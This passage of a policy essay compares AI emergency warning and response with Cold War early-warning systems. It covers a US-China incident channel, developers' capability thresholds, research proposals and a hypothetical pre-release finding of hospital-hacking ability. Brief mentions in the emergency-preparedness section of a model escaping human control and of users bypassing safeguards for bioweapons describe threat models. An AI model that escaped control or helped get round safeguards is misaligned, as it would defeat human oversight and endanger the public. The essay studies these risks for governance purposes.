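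The channel with China took longer to arrange. In 2023 the two governments discussed a "red phone" for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September they agreed to set up a channel for incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that they had not announced a start date, the kinds of incident it would cover or what information they would share. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly, the Russian state outlet Sputnik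 reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments were still developing it on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger for using the US-China channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that both would then have to agree on a threshold. The United States has no such national requirement. A company can report an incident to the federal government voluntarily, but if it reports only what the law requires, an American warning to China could depend on whether a California state office decides to forward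 the report.

### Company thresholds as alert levels

The largest developers have set themselves something like alert levels. They name a dangerous ability in advance, test their models for it and say which safeguards will follow if a model has it. As with DEFCON, the basic idea is to agree on measures before an emergency, though companies don't usually make the comparison.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. If a model reaches "High," OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical," OpenAI must also have them during development. A model at the Critical level for cybersecurity could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

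On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the company's highest alert level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Two days later OpenAI began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, so the Critical rating restricted the release but did not prevent it.

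That February, Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The main argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. NATO's governments had a similar problem with mobilizing at different times, although they were trying to act together.

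This contrast doesn't prove that OpenAI is more cautious. Its 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, although it no longer had a general pledge to do so. But outsiders can't plan around a pause that is optional for the company.

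SB 53 gives these thresholds some legal weight, because a large developer must publish its framework and follow it. Unlike a Cold War commander, who could not lower the requirements of DEFCON 2 to save money, the developer can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The company also decides whether its model has reached the threshold, so it does both jobs that Senators Hart and Goldwater wanted to separate in missile warning. It may be tempted to overlook a danger, since admitting one may reduce its sales. OpenAI did class its own flagship model as Critical, which suggests companies can resist this temptation, but this is only one case.

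### Proposals for warning and response

Researchers had proposed parts of a warning system before most of these laws existed. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues called for developers to test whether a model could do serious harm and whether it was inclined to. The results would inform policymakers and guide the developer's decisions about training and release. Intelligence analysts had long made a similar distinction between an enemy's capabilities and its intentions, and found intentions much harder to judge.

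*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a central coordinator to receive reports of dangerous AI abilities from developers and others. It would pass the important ones to "defenders," the agencies and companies able to respond, to give them as much time as possible to prepare. Such a coordinator would have known to send OpenAI's email to more than one inbox in Australia, but it would still only have produced warnings, with no power to make a defender act.

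*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), drew on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. It examined whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: a model escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Working through specific cases seems more useful than asking whether a government is ready in general, because each case needs a different response.

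Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests more narrowly that states could use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential safety reports securely. This would be relatively easy and would give more officials the same information, but most of them would have no more power over the developer than New York does.

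### A dangerous ability found before release

Suppose a government institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into hospital networks on its own after a one-line instruction. The developer plans to release the model in two weeks.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before release by agreement with developers. If it found a danger, it would tell the developer, and presumably its own minister and the government's cybersecurity experts. The minister could ask the company to wait, but Britain has no frontier AI law that would let the minister order it to. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an emergency is about to occur, but these lapse after a week unless Parliament approves them, and last at most 30 days. To use the Act against a developer that would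 probably be in California, the minister would have to argue that an unreleased product already amounted to an emergency.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, also relies largely on voluntary testing. It could alert the developer and the commerce secretary, who could take the matter to Clayton or the President. No federal law specifically lets any of them stop a release. The President might try to use defense production or emergency economic powers, and the department might restrict exports of the model's weights, but these powers probably do not cover an ordinary release to American customers.

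Under the California and New York laws, the finding would not be a critical incident because no hospital had been attacked. A large developer would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it released the model, so hospitals might first read about the danger on the day criminals could start using the model.

The European Commission has the best legal case for stopping a release. Its AI Office could receive the finding from the developer, a foreign institute or the scientific panel. It could demand documents, consult the board of member states and test the model itself. The Commission could then order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer if it refused. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's power is less certain in these two weeks than afterward.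 The process might also take longer than two weeks, and an order would cover only the European market.

In all three places, the developer's chief executive could stop the release that afternoon.

### Where the Cold War comparison fails

The largest difference from the Cold War is that, with AI, no one party has the authority, the means and the duty to act on a warning. Kennedy had authority over the response and the means to carry it out, and he had publicly promised to act. AI companies hold most of the evidence and the means, while the public expects governments to protect it. The Commission has authority that it is not required to use, and California's emergency office, which must read the reports, has no authority over the model.

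AI dangers also don't come from a single adversary. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, VOA reports. A government that learned of an accident might want the developer to stop training, but that would not stop a criminal who already has a copy of the model. Cold War planners had to consider several kinds of attack, but they knew to watch the Soviet military.

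Cold War warning analysts such as Cynthia Grabo had lists of indicators based on what an army must do before it fights. AI has no agreed equivalent. Developers choose their own thresholds and tests, and some laws use computing power as a rough sign of danger because it is easy to measure. But AI evaluators have an advantage over those analysts because they can run a model again to see whether it still breaks into a network. This is closer to sending a U-2 over Cuba than to guessing what Khrushchev wants, though a test can still miss what a model would do in other circumstances.

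Some dangers are also easier to respond to than others. If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can cut it off within minutes, which is easier than recalling an army. If the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions proposals for mandatory "kill switches," which would help only with models that someone still controls. In other cases the useful response is to protect likely targets such as hospitals, and no single developer or official can protect them all.

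### The case against a mandated responder

One way to fill the gap would be to name an official who must act on serious AI warnings. The first problem is false alarms. Missile warning officers could check satellite data against radar, but a finding about a new model may rest on one institute's test. If the test is wrong, the official delays a useful product needlessly. A brief delay while a second team repeats the test would often still be justified because, as with a military warning, even an unlikely disaster can warrant a small precaution. An open-ended ban would need much better evidence.

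A more serious worry is that an official who can stop any model can also use that power to punish a company that has criticized the government, or to help its rival. Courts can limit this, as they can in the EU, but a judge who knows little about the model may defer to the official who claims that it is dangerous. Such a claim is harder to check when the warning behind it is secret, as a detailed warning about how to break into hospitals would have to be for a while.

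Restrictions may also come too early. Clayton thinks that falling behind would increase the danger from America's adversaries, and Anthropic's new policy reflects a similar fear about competitors. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause by one country, but it is less convincing against a two-week delay. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI regulation as a whole, so it is little help in judging the cost of a power that officials would rarely use.

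These objections are weaker if the official only has to decide by a deadline and give reasons, and may decide to do nothing. Even then, he would probably be too cautious, because people would blame him if a model he allowed shut down a hospital, but few would notice the benefits lost when he held back a safe one.
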